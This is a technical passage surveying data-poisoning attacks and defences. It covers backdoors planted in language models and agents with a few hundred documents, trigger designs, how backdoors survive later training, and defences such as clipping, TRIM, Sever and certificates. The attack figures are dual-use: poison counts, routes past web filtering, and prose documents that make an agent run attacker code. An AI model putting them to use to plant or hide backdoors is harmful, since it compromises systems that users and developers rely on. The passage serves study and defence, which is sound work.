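The figures for Gradient Canceling probably overstate what an attacker restricted to valid images could do, because they appear to be for unclipped images, and clipping considerably reduced the damage on handwritten digits. Lu and colleagues started every retrained classifier from the same random seed, so the table does not show how much the results vary between runs. A later attack could still do more damage than these figures show, just as Gradient Canceling more than doubled the damage of the 2022 attack at fractions of 3% and 10%.

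In 2026, Halder and colleagues studied general damage in language models. They corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens (words and word fragments) and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity on clean text rose by a proportion of roughly $C\varepsilon^a$. At a comparable stage of training, both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models.

If this law holds as training sets grow, a fixed number of poisoned tokens does less damage because they make up a smaller share of the data. The experiments do not test this directly, because each comparison used the same amount of training data for the clean and poisoned models, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share rose together.

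### Why errors on rare inputs take fewer points

A model that misclassifies most clean images has a large clean gradient, whose total grows with the number of clean images. A model that is wrong about only one image, or only about inputs that contain a trigger, still fits the clean data well, so its clean gradient is close to zero. The poison then has little gradient to cancel, however many clean images there are.

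In two attacks on image classifiers, changing one prediction took far fewer poisoned images than lowering overall accuracy. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues changed a network's prediction for one chosen photograph by adding correctly labelled images that looked normal. One poisoned image was enough when the builder retrained only the last layer of an existing network, and about 50 were enough when training changed every layer. The 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues also kept the correct labels, but needed 1,050 images to lower overall accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

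Large models differ from the earlier examples in another way. Developers often train them on each example only once, with a small update after each batch of examples, and stop before the loss reaches a minimum. The version of the running example whose second feature is zero in every clean point shows what this does to the count. The attacker again adds points that have only that feature, with label $+1$. The model makes one pass through the data under the logistic loss, without regularisation, and updates its weights after each point. A poisoned point then raises the second weight $v$ by

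$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Clean points leave $v$ unchanged. To raise $v$ from 0 to 1, the attacker needs 27 poisoned points at $\eta=0.1$ and 272 at $\eta=0.01$. These numbers are the same for a thousand clean points as for a billion.

The backdoor can still fade. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.001$ and $\eta=0.1$, each clean point shrinks $v$ by 0.01%, so 10,000 clean points after the last poisoned one reduce it from 1 to 0.37. In a real network, training on clean examples also changes weights that the backdoor uses, which can weaken it directly.

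### Which documents reach the training set

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can choose the tokens and their order but cannot make a token larger, so no document corresponds to a point at a distance of 1,000. The one-point result that Peinemann and colleagues proved for ReLU networks depends on an input vector of very large magnitude, which an attacker cannot create with text.

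The text also has to survive collection and cleaning. Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, supplies most or all of the documents in several open training sets, and developers filter these pages for quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a web page an attacker has poisoned by posting comments has a 0.13% chance of getting through every stage into the training set.

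At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set must post on about 192,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Their results suggest that the added text does not make a page fare worse in quality filtering.

Other routes, such as editing Wikipedia, may be more efficient. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set.

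### Two hundred and fifty documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues put poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their counts apply to documents that have already passed any filters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier research had found best for a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, so the data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

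For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary document, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

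To test the models, they compared the perplexity of the text that each one generated after 300 prompts, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

These results rule out the need to poison a fixed fraction of the training data, which would have required more than 20 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest. The number needed may not be exactly constant, since the minimum for each model lies between 100 and 250 and could vary by a factor of up to 2.5. But a large difference is unlikely, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs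 with 500.

The poisoned documents may be less realistic than the counts. A quality filter should fairly easily catch a page that ends in hundreds of random tokens, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their documents would pass one.

### Whether the count or the fraction decides

Model size and data size rose together in most of those runs, but in further experiments Souly and colleagues kept the model the same. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied both the share of poisoned samples in a batch and how often poisoned batches appeared.

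The attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned samples the model had seen. When each batch contained more poisoned samples, the attack needed somewhat more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and denser batches provide fewer updates for the same number of samples.

The experiments also started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through Pythia's original training. With the same learning rate, four batches containing only poison planted the backdoor regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen.

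The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests if they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a formula they fitted to the results, this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data size, so the hundredfold increase adds only three or four poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

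They repeated the language-switching attack by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In the one-pass example, that number would fall 16-fold, so real training follows the example only loosely.

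Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from additional clean data. This cannot fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned points needed also stayed roughly constant when only the amount of clean data changed. A simpler explanation, consistent with the one-pass example, is that most clean text is unrelated to the trigger and so hardly affects how the model responds to it.

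The design of the Llama experiment fits this explanation. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, and the rest of the set was harmless instructions. Adding clean data therefore did not add examples that counteracted the backdoor. If a builder added many harmful requests with refusals, the attacker might need more poison.

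*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their fraction of the data matters more for a more elaborate behaviour, in which an AI agent makes a hidden call to a software tool. It used 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. When the runs were grouped by poisoned fraction, success showed no steady trend.

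The number of poisoned examples therefore determined whether the attack worked, but the attack needed roughly ten times as many as switching GPT-3.5-turbo to German did. This was also well above the tens of examples that *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes as common in earlier backdoor research. The models and training settings differ, so the complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the gap.

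The fraction still matters to an attacker who wants to avoid detection. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples trained the model to show the behaviour only on inputs with the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a defender could find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. An attacker needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor but, to stay hidden, no more poisoned examples than clean ones.

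### Harmful actions and later training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data also needs the backdoor to survive whatever the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that it often weakens. When they continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison. In the Llama experiment, when all the poison came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

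Training aimed directly at the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models with 90 or 180 examples, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these question-answer pairs greatly reduced the attack's success rate. Similar training brought the rate for a poisoned Pythia model almost to zero. But a real developer may not know which behaviour to train against.

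Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and a more complete training process. Their backdoor caused an agent that operates a computer's command line to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, first by fine-tuning on example answers, then by training on human preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

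They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can occur in a user's own request. For each test prompt, they ran the agent 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. The table shows the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded after all the training.

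| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance of success on any single attempt is lower than these figures. The poisoned models never issued the command on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

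All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same poison, so the difference in their results came from size alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. They expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

Clean training after the poisoning barely weakened the file-path backdoor in the largest model. The success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The results with GPT-3.5-turbo and Pythia may have differed because Souly and colleagues trained their models directly against the planted behaviour. The clean data in the agent study covered general helpfulness, safety and command-line skills, and probably contained little that contradicted the backdoor.

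The content of the poisoned documents mattered as much as their number. One version used sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command, while the other stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose. At the same share of tokens, the attack on the largest model with the file-path trigger succeeded 3.2% of the time using conversations and 92.7% using prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a learned belief intact. The prose is also harder to filter out because it does not look like a conversation with an agent.

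They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on smaller amounts of poison, using the prose documents and the rare string, with one run at each amount.

| Share of training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The two lowest results are in the wrong order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Results do vary a lot between runs. The 20.0% comes from one of three runs that averaged 10.5%, so the other two averaged less than 6%.

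The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of poisoned text made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish reliably, but made the 4-billion-parameter agent run the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The agent was trained further after the poisoning and the gibberish model was not, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour itself. The agent experiment also does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters, because both fell together while the clean data stayed the same.

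## Defences against points placed far from the data

Unlike a word, a numerical feature can be made larger, and it may have no upper limit unless the model's builder sets one. Without a limit, one poisoned point can make the classifier in the running example misclassify all 1,000 clean points. Several simple defences prevent this, and most raise the number of poisoned points needed by a predictable amount.

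### Range checks, clipping and normalising

A range check rejects any point with a feature outside a permitted interval. Clipping keeps the point but moves the feature to the nearest end of the interval. Suppose the builder of the running example clips every feature to the interval $[-R, R]$, with $R\ge1$ so that the clean points don't move. A poisoned point at $x=1{,}001$, which could flip the classifier on its own, then becomes a point at $x=R$. The attacker's feasible set is now $|x|\le R$, and the attacker needs more than $1{,}000/R$ points instead of one. The attacker needs the same number under a range check, because an attacker who knows the limit can place the points at $x=R$.

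Tightening the limit until it also clips the clean points does not increase the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. At $R=0.5$, clipping halves the pull of each clean point as well, so the attacker still needs 1,001 points.

When a feature has no natural range, the builder has to estimate the limit from training data that may contain poisoned points. The largest value in the data is useless as a limit, because the attacker can set it. The 99th percentile of $|x|$ is better. Ten poisoned points make up less than 1% of the training set, so the limit stays at 1 wherever they lie. But twelve points at distance 100 make up 1.2%, so they raise the limit to 100, and their combined pull of 1,200 flips the classifier.

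Clipping each feature separately still allows long vectors when there are many features. A vector with $d$ features, all at the limit $R$, has length $R\sqrt d$, which is about $72R$ for the 5,116 features of the Enron emails. To prevent this, the builder can shorten any vector longer than $R$, or normalise the data by giving every vector length 1. Under the hinge and logistic losses, no normalised point has a gradient longer than 1. In the running example, normalising keeps only the sign of each feature, and the attacker needs 1,001 points. Normalising also discards any information that the length carried. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, also called normalising, does not help because it shrinks clean and poisoned points by the same factor, so one distant point still outweighs the rest.

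The distance filter can be stricter than clipping because it uses the label. In the running example, the clean points with label $-1$ lie at $x=-1$, so a filter with radius $r$ around that centre admits wrongly labelled points only up to $x=r-1$. The attacker then needs more than $1{,}000/(r-1)$ points, as long as the poison does not move the centre. But real classes are spread out, so the builder has to choose a larger radius.

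These limits do little in directions that the clean data don't use. In the earlier example, where the second feature is always zero in the clean data, one poisoned point planted a backdoor. If the builder clips every feature to between $-1$ and $1$, in both training and use, the attacker needs two points. Two copies of $(0,\,0.7)$ with label $+1$ give the second feature a weight of 1.4, enough to change the class of the input $(-1,0)$ when the attacker raises its second feature to 1.

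### Extreme responses and extreme inputs

In the running regression example, adding either of the earlier poisoned points, $(x,y)=(1,-2001)$ or $(2000,-2001)$, to the 1,000 clean points makes least squares produce a weight of exactly $-1$ instead of the correct weight of 1. The table shows the weight that training produces under various defences when one of these two points is added.

| Defence | With $(1,-2001)$ | With $(2000,-2001)$ |
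|---|---|---|
| None | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Inputs clipped to $\pm1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Inputs and responses clipped to $\pm1$ | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Huber loss, $\delta=1$ | 0.999 | $-1.000$ |
| Each example's gradient clipped to length 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| TRIM | 1 | $-1.000$ from almost every start |
| Sever, removing one point | 1 | 1 |

The Huber loss is a standard tool of robust statistics. For a residual $r=w^\top x-y$, it equals

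$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta|r|-\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each point's gradient is $\psi(r)\,x$, where $\psi(r)$ is the residual clipped to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. When $\delta=1$, a point with $x=1$ therefore contributes a gradient of magnitude at most 1, however extreme its response, and the point $(1,-2001)$ lowers the weight only to 0.999.

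But the gradient also contains the factor $x$, which the loss does not limit. At $x=2{,}000$, the poisoned point's gradient can reach 2,000 in magnitude, while the clean points' gradients add up to at most 1,000. Once $x$ exceeds 1,000, one point can produce any negative weight. At $x=1{,}001$, for example, a response of $-5{,}005$ gives a weight of about $-5$. Lu and colleagues prove this for every convex loss that grows without limit in the residual. A bounded loss avoids the problem but is not convex.

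Gradient clipping limits both factors. At each training step, the builder shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit $G$, then averages the gradients. In linear regression the gradient is $rx$, so this clips the residual $r$ at $G/\|x\|$, which gives a Huber loss whose threshold shrinks as the input gets longer. As with clipped features, the attacker in the classification example needs more than $1{,}000/G$ points if $G\ge1$.

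Clipping gradients does not help when the damage comes from small changes to many examples. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) describes an attack that alters every training image to make the data useless for training. Differentially private training, which clips each gradient and adds random noise, did not substantially improve the model trained on the altered images.

Tests on real data suggest that the protection from the Huber loss depends on the inputs being realistic. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*) attacked models that predict a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Their attack takes realistic inputs and moves each response to the opposite end of its permitted range. With 2% poison, the average error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, but the error of Huber regression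 rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used a stronger attack that moves inputs as well as responses. On house prices, it raised the squared error of ridge regression 60-fold, and the error with Huber regression was 3.3 times as large again. They attribute the failure to the similarity between their poisoned points and the clean data. This explanation is only partly convincing, because they also found that the most effective points lie near the corners of the permitted range, and Müller and colleagues point out that real data rarely lie there. The Huber loss does not limit the influence of such unusual inputs, which may explain the failure, although the two tests also differ in their data and in how much poison they used.

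### TRIM: refitting on the points with the smallest residuals

Jagielski and colleagues propose TRIM as an alternative. The builder has $n+m$ training points and knows that $m$ of them are poisoned, but not which. TRIM then works as follows:

- choose $n$ of the points at random and fit a regression model to them;
- compute the residual of every training point under this model;
- refit the model on the $n$ points with the smallest residuals;
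- repeat the last two steps until the loss stops changing.

Neither choosing the points with the smallest residuals nor refitting can increase the loss on the chosen points. There are finitely many ways to choose $n$ points, so the procedure must end.

The accuracy guarantee concerns the best possible solution, meaning the model and the set of $n$ points that together have the lowest loss. At most $m$ of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least $n-m$ are clean. The total loss on the chosen points cannot exceed that of the clean data under the clean model, because choosing exactly the clean points was one of the options. Dividing by the number of clean points chosen gives

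$$\text{MSE on those clean points}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{clean}}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average training loss and $\varepsilon=m/n$ must be below 1. At $\varepsilon=20\%$, the error on these points is at most 1.25 times the clean loss. The bound makes no assumption about where the poison lies. But it says nothing about the clean points that TRIM leaves out, and the procedure may not find the best solution.

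The running example shows how the search can fail. With the poisoned point $(1,-2001)$, the first fit usually has a weight of about $-1$. The poisoned point's residual is then about 2,000 and each clean point's is about 2, so TRIM drops the poisoned point and the next fit is correct. With $(2000,-2001)$, the first fit also has a weight of about $-1$, but the poisoned point's residual is about 1, smaller than that of any clean point, so TRIM keeps it, drops a clean point and stops. TRIM then finds the right answer only if the random start leaves out the poisoned point, which has a probability of one in 1,001. Jagielski and colleagues exclude inputs this extreme by scaling all features and responses to between 0 and 1, so in practice TRIM also needs a range check.

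In experiments where poison made up between 4% and 20% of the training set, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's when predicting warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. With RANSAC, an older method that fits models to random subsets of the data, the error on house prices was 4.7 times the clean model's.

These results rely on the builder knowing the number of poisoned points. When Müller and colleagues added 4% poison and gave TRIM different estimates, an estimate that was too low left poison in the data, and one that was too high discarded useful clean points. Their version, iTrim, tries several estimates and compares the training loss for each. The loss falls steeply until all the poison is removed and then levels off, so iTrim uses the first estimate at which the loss has nearly stopped changing. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, this reduced the median error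 across seven kinds of model from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the error of 8.49 without poison. The loss changes sharply because the poisoned responses were so extreme. An attacker who uses subtler points could make this change harder to detect, and stealthy poison has already defeated TRIM even when it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

### Sever: removing points with extreme gradients

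A distant input can give a point a small residual, but it cannot hide the gradient with which that point holds the model in place. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use this to detect outliers in both regression and classification. Their method repeats these steps:

- train a model on the points that remain;
- compute each point's gradient $g_i$ at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient $\bar g$;
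- find the direction $v$ in which these centred gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them;
- give each point the score $\big((g_i-\bar g)^\top v\big)^2$ and remove points with high scores.

In the running example, the poisoned point $(2000,-2001)$ makes the trained weight $-1$. Each clean point then has gradient $-2$ and score 4. The poisoned point has gradient 2,000 and score 4,000,000, so Sever removes it.

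The singular vector matters when there are many features; in one dimension, removing the longest gradients would work just as well. If honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, their typical length is $\sigma\sqrt d$. A filter based on length must also keep poisoned gradients of that length, even if they all point the same way. A poisoned share $s$ of the training set can then shift the average gradient by about $s\sigma\sqrt d$, which grows with the number of features.

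Sever measures the variance along the direction in which the poison pulls. Poisoned gradients at distance $D$ along that direction add about $sD^2$ to the variance. To keep this from standing out against $\sigma^2$, the attacker has to keep $D$ below about $\sigma/\sqrt s$, and the average gradient then shifts by at most

$$sD\approx\sigma\sqrt s .$$

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form in which the number of features no longer appears. The guarantee holds with probability at least 90%, provided that the honest gradients have bounded variance in every direction at all permitted weights and that their average is close to the true one. It covers an attacker who can delete honest points as well as add poisoned ones. For convex losses, it also limits how far the model's loss on clean data can exceed the lowest possible loss.

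The attacker therefore needs a poisoned share of at least some constant times $(\|\bar g_{\text{clean}}\|/\sigma)^2$, where $\|\bar g_{\text{clean}}\|$ is the length of the average clean gradient at a target model. This holds however far out the poisoned points lie, so one point is no longer enough once the clean data set is large.

The version with a proof removes points at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and stops when the variance is low enough. In experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a set proportion of points, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds. They chose this proportion using the true amount of poison, which a real builder would have to estimate.

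Sever was tested on the Enron emails against attacks by Koh and colleagues that had passed five common filters. With 1% poison, the most effective attack raised the error from 3% to 7.3%. Under other defences, the error reached between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, the error was still as high as 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Some poisoned emails had no gradient in the first round because the model classified them correctly with a margin above 1. The model began to misclassify these emails only after Sever had removed other poisoned ones, and they then received high scores. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six most effective attacks.

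### Sever against poison that stays in range

The points in that test had to satisfy filters, but nobody had optimised them against Sever. Lu and colleagues tested Sever against their Gradient Canceling attack on handwritten digits, with unrestricted poisoned images and with poisoned images clipped to the range of the clean data. Sever removed the same number of points as the attacker had added. The table shows the loss of test accuracy in percentage points.

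| Model and poisoning fraction | Unclipped poison, without → with Sever | Clipped poison, without → with Sever |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3% | 22.8 → 12.8 | 11.3 → 9.7 |
| Logistic regression, 10% | 63.8 → 59.8 | 26.8 → 25.5 |
| Logistic regression, 100% | 67.0 → 65.0 | 29.0 → 27.9 |
| Convolutional network, 3% | 9.6 → 5.6 | 5.9 → 4.4 |
| Convolutional network, 10% | 20.1 → 16.6 | 12.5 → 11.3 |

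At a poison fraction of 3%, Sever recovered 10.0 of the 22.8 points that logistic regression had lost to unclipped poison, but only 1.6 of the 11.3 lost to clipped poison. Sever works best against poison placed far from the data. For a builder who can use both defences, clipping was more valuable. It saved 11.5 points on its own, though perhaps fewer against an attacker who optimises within the range, and Sever then saved another 1.6.

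Sever also recovered little from unclipped poison at higher fractions, possibly because each poisoned point stands out less when there are more of them. Without a regulariser, the zero-gradient condition requires the poisoned gradients to cancel the clean ones, so the average poisoned gradient is $1/\varepsilon$ times as long as the average clean gradient. That is 33 times as long at a fraction of 3%, 10 times at 10% and the same length at 100%.

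Two other defences did worse in the same experiments. The first removes data points with a high estimated influence on the model, and the second trains on randomly altered copies of the data. The first recovered 0.8 points for logistic regression against unclipped poison at 3%, and the second recovered 0.2. Neither recovered more than about 0.1 against clipped poison.

A builder can replace the ordinary average of the gradients at every training step with a robust one, instead of filtering only after the model has been fitted. Earlier methods were slow or needed to know how clean gradients are distributed. Lee, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe a robust average that needs no such knowledge and whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. They motivate it by noting that many attacks produce outlier gradients.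 The limit on how far poison can shift the average is nearly optimal, and the method neutralised ten poisoning attacks in their tests.

Removing outliers has little effect when the poisoned examples are not outliers. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that trains a language model to refuse requests on chosen topics. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the data at random would. They suggest that the poisoned examples did not have an unusually high loss because the model had already learned to refuse requests during safety training. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* gives a similar reason why six defences did little against its ordinary-looking poisoned files.

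### The cost to honest but rare data

Filters also remove honest points. A builder who discards the most unusual 5% of the Enron training emails loses about 207 honest ones if there is no poison. With 124 poisoned emails added, even a 5% filter that caught all of them would discard at least 89 honest emails.

These defences lose accuracy mainly on unusual cases. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied photographs of birds in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and photographs of faces in which blond men are rare. They applied EPIc, a defence that removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. EPIc removed rare examples along with the poison, which lowered accuracy on the worst-served group, in one case from 55% to 41%. Such a drop can go unnoticed in overall accuracy because the group is so small.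 *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022) found that many of the defences it tested increased robustness but reduced fairness between groups.

A builder might try to protect rare groups by giving their examples more weight. When nobody has labelled the groups, one popular method trains a preliminary model and repeats the examples that model gets wrong. In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, this method picked out about 95% to 97% of the rarest group, but also 98% to 100% of the poison. Repeating the poisoned examples made attacks more effective, in one case raising the success rate from 0% to over 97%. Adding a poisoning defence did not solve the problem, because a strict filter removed too many of the rare examples and a lenient one left poison for the method to repeat.

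Rare data keeps more influence under clipping than under removal, because a clipped point stays in the training set with its original label. If 10 of the honest points in the running example lay at $x=50$, clipping to $\pm10$ would reduce each one's pull at $w=0$ from 50 to 10, while a range check at the same limit would delete them.

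## Guarantees against poisoned points that look normal

Filters and robust losses work on points that stand out. When poisoned points resemble clean ones, a builder may still be able to prove a limit on the harm they do. Such a proof is called a certificate. It covers every attack of a given size, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that researchers tried. Some certificates require the poisoned points to lie in a feasible set, while others depend only on how many poisoned points there are.

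### A limit on the loss inside a feasible set

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a builder who discards every point outside a feasible set and trains on the rest with a convex loss. They bound the test loss that any attack with $m=\varepsilon n$ points can cause, using three approximations:

- With enough data and suitable regularisation, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
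- Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned points' losses can only increase the total.
- If the filter removes no clean points that matter much, the trained model is close to the one that minimises the loss on all the clean points and the poison inside the feasible set.

Together these give an approximate upper limit on the test loss:

$$M=\max_{\text{feasible poison}}\;\min_w\;\Big[\bar L_{\text{clean}}(w)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\ell(w;x,y)\Big].$$

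$M$ is hard to compute, because the attacker has to choose all $m$ points together and anticipate how training will respond. Exchanging the maximum and the minimum makes it easier. The builder now picks a model first, and the attacker sees it before choosing the poison. That can only help the attacker, so the result is at least $M$. The attacker's best reply to a fixed model is to put all $m$ points wherever the loss is highest, which gives

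$$M\;\le\;\min_w U(w),\qquad U(w)=\bar L_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon\max_{\text{feasible}}\ell(w;x,y).$$

Every $w$ gives a valid upper limit on $M$, so an imperfect search for the minimum makes the limit looser but not wrong. The limit $\bar L_{\text{clean}}(w_c)+\varepsilon(1+\text{Size})$ from Suya and colleagues amounts to choosing the clean model $w_c$ as $w$.

In the running example with the hinge loss and $|x|\le R$, a feasible point's loss is at most $1+R|w|$. As long as $\varepsilon R$ is below 1, the best choice is $w=1$, and the limit is $\varepsilon(1+R)$. With $R=1$ and 3% poison, the limit is 0.06. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model can misclassify at most 6% of the clean points, compared with 9% from the formula with Size. In fact it misclassifies none of them, and the whole 0.06 is the loss on the poisoned points, which the model doesn't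 fit. When $\varepsilon R$ exceeds 1, the best choice is $w=0$ and the limit is $1+\varepsilon$, which allows any error rate. The attacker can also flip the classifier in this case.

Steinhardt and colleagues compute the limit by running the original version of the min-max attack and taking the lowest value of $U(w)$ among the models it produces as it runs. For a fixed feasible set, the gap between the loss this attack causes and the limit on $M$ shrinks as the number of points grows.

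The certificate does not extend to neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a developer under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model.

### Filters fitted on clean and on poisoned data

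Steinhardt and colleagues tested SVMs protected by both the distance and slab filters. One version of the filters used the true class centres, which poison cannot move. The other used centres computed from the poisoned training set, as a real builder would have to.

| Data set | Poisoning fraction | Error without poison | Error with filters fitted on clean data | Error with filters fitted on poisoned data |
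|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified limit 7%) | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified limit 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

With clean filters, the two image data sets are safe even at 30% poison, but the IMDB reviews are not safe at 3%. The reviews have almost 90,000 features, and the many irrelevant ones enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. On both IMDB and Enron, the limit was much higher than the loss the attack achieved, partly because the limit allows fractional word counts, while the attack has to use whole numbers.

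The running example shows why poisoned centres matter much at 30% but little at 3%. Each class has 500 clean points, and a distance filter keeps points within 2 of their class centre. If the filter uses the clean centre, $x=-1$, points labelled $-1$ can lie no further out than $x=1$, and the attacker needs 1,001 of them to flip the classifier. If the filter recomputes the centre, $m$ copies of a poisoned point shift the centre towards them and can lie as far out as $1+m/250$. With 30 copies, that limit is only 1.12. With 391 copies, it is 2.56 and their combined pull exceeds 1,000, so the attacker needs 391 points instead of 1,001. The filter still keeps every clean point.

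On MNIST 1–7, the attack did something similar in many dimensions. It placed nearly all the poison in one spot, which moved a class centre and rotated the slab, so the poison could lie well outside the original feasible set. But the worst training loss was only 0.12 at poison fractions up to 5%, so the data set remained safe. These limits are less certain than those for clean filters, because Steinhardt and colleagues had to search for the attacker's best response partly by random sampling.

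### Models that vote

A builder can avoid assumptions about where poisoned points lie by limiting how much of the final model any one point can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A hash function, which turns a sample's content into a number, assigns each sample to a part. Adding a sample therefore changes one part and at most one vote. Altering a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because its new content may put it in a different part.

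Suppose 11 models vote on an email, 8 for "spam" and 3 for "not spam". In the worst case, each poisoned point turns one spam vote into a vote for the other side. One point makes the vote 7–4, two make it 6–5 and three make it 5–6. The prediction therefore withstands two poisoned points, whatever they contain. In general, if $v_1$ models vote for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

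$$\Big\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

points, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, 1 has to be subtracted from the gap first.) No prediction can withstand more than $k/2$ points.

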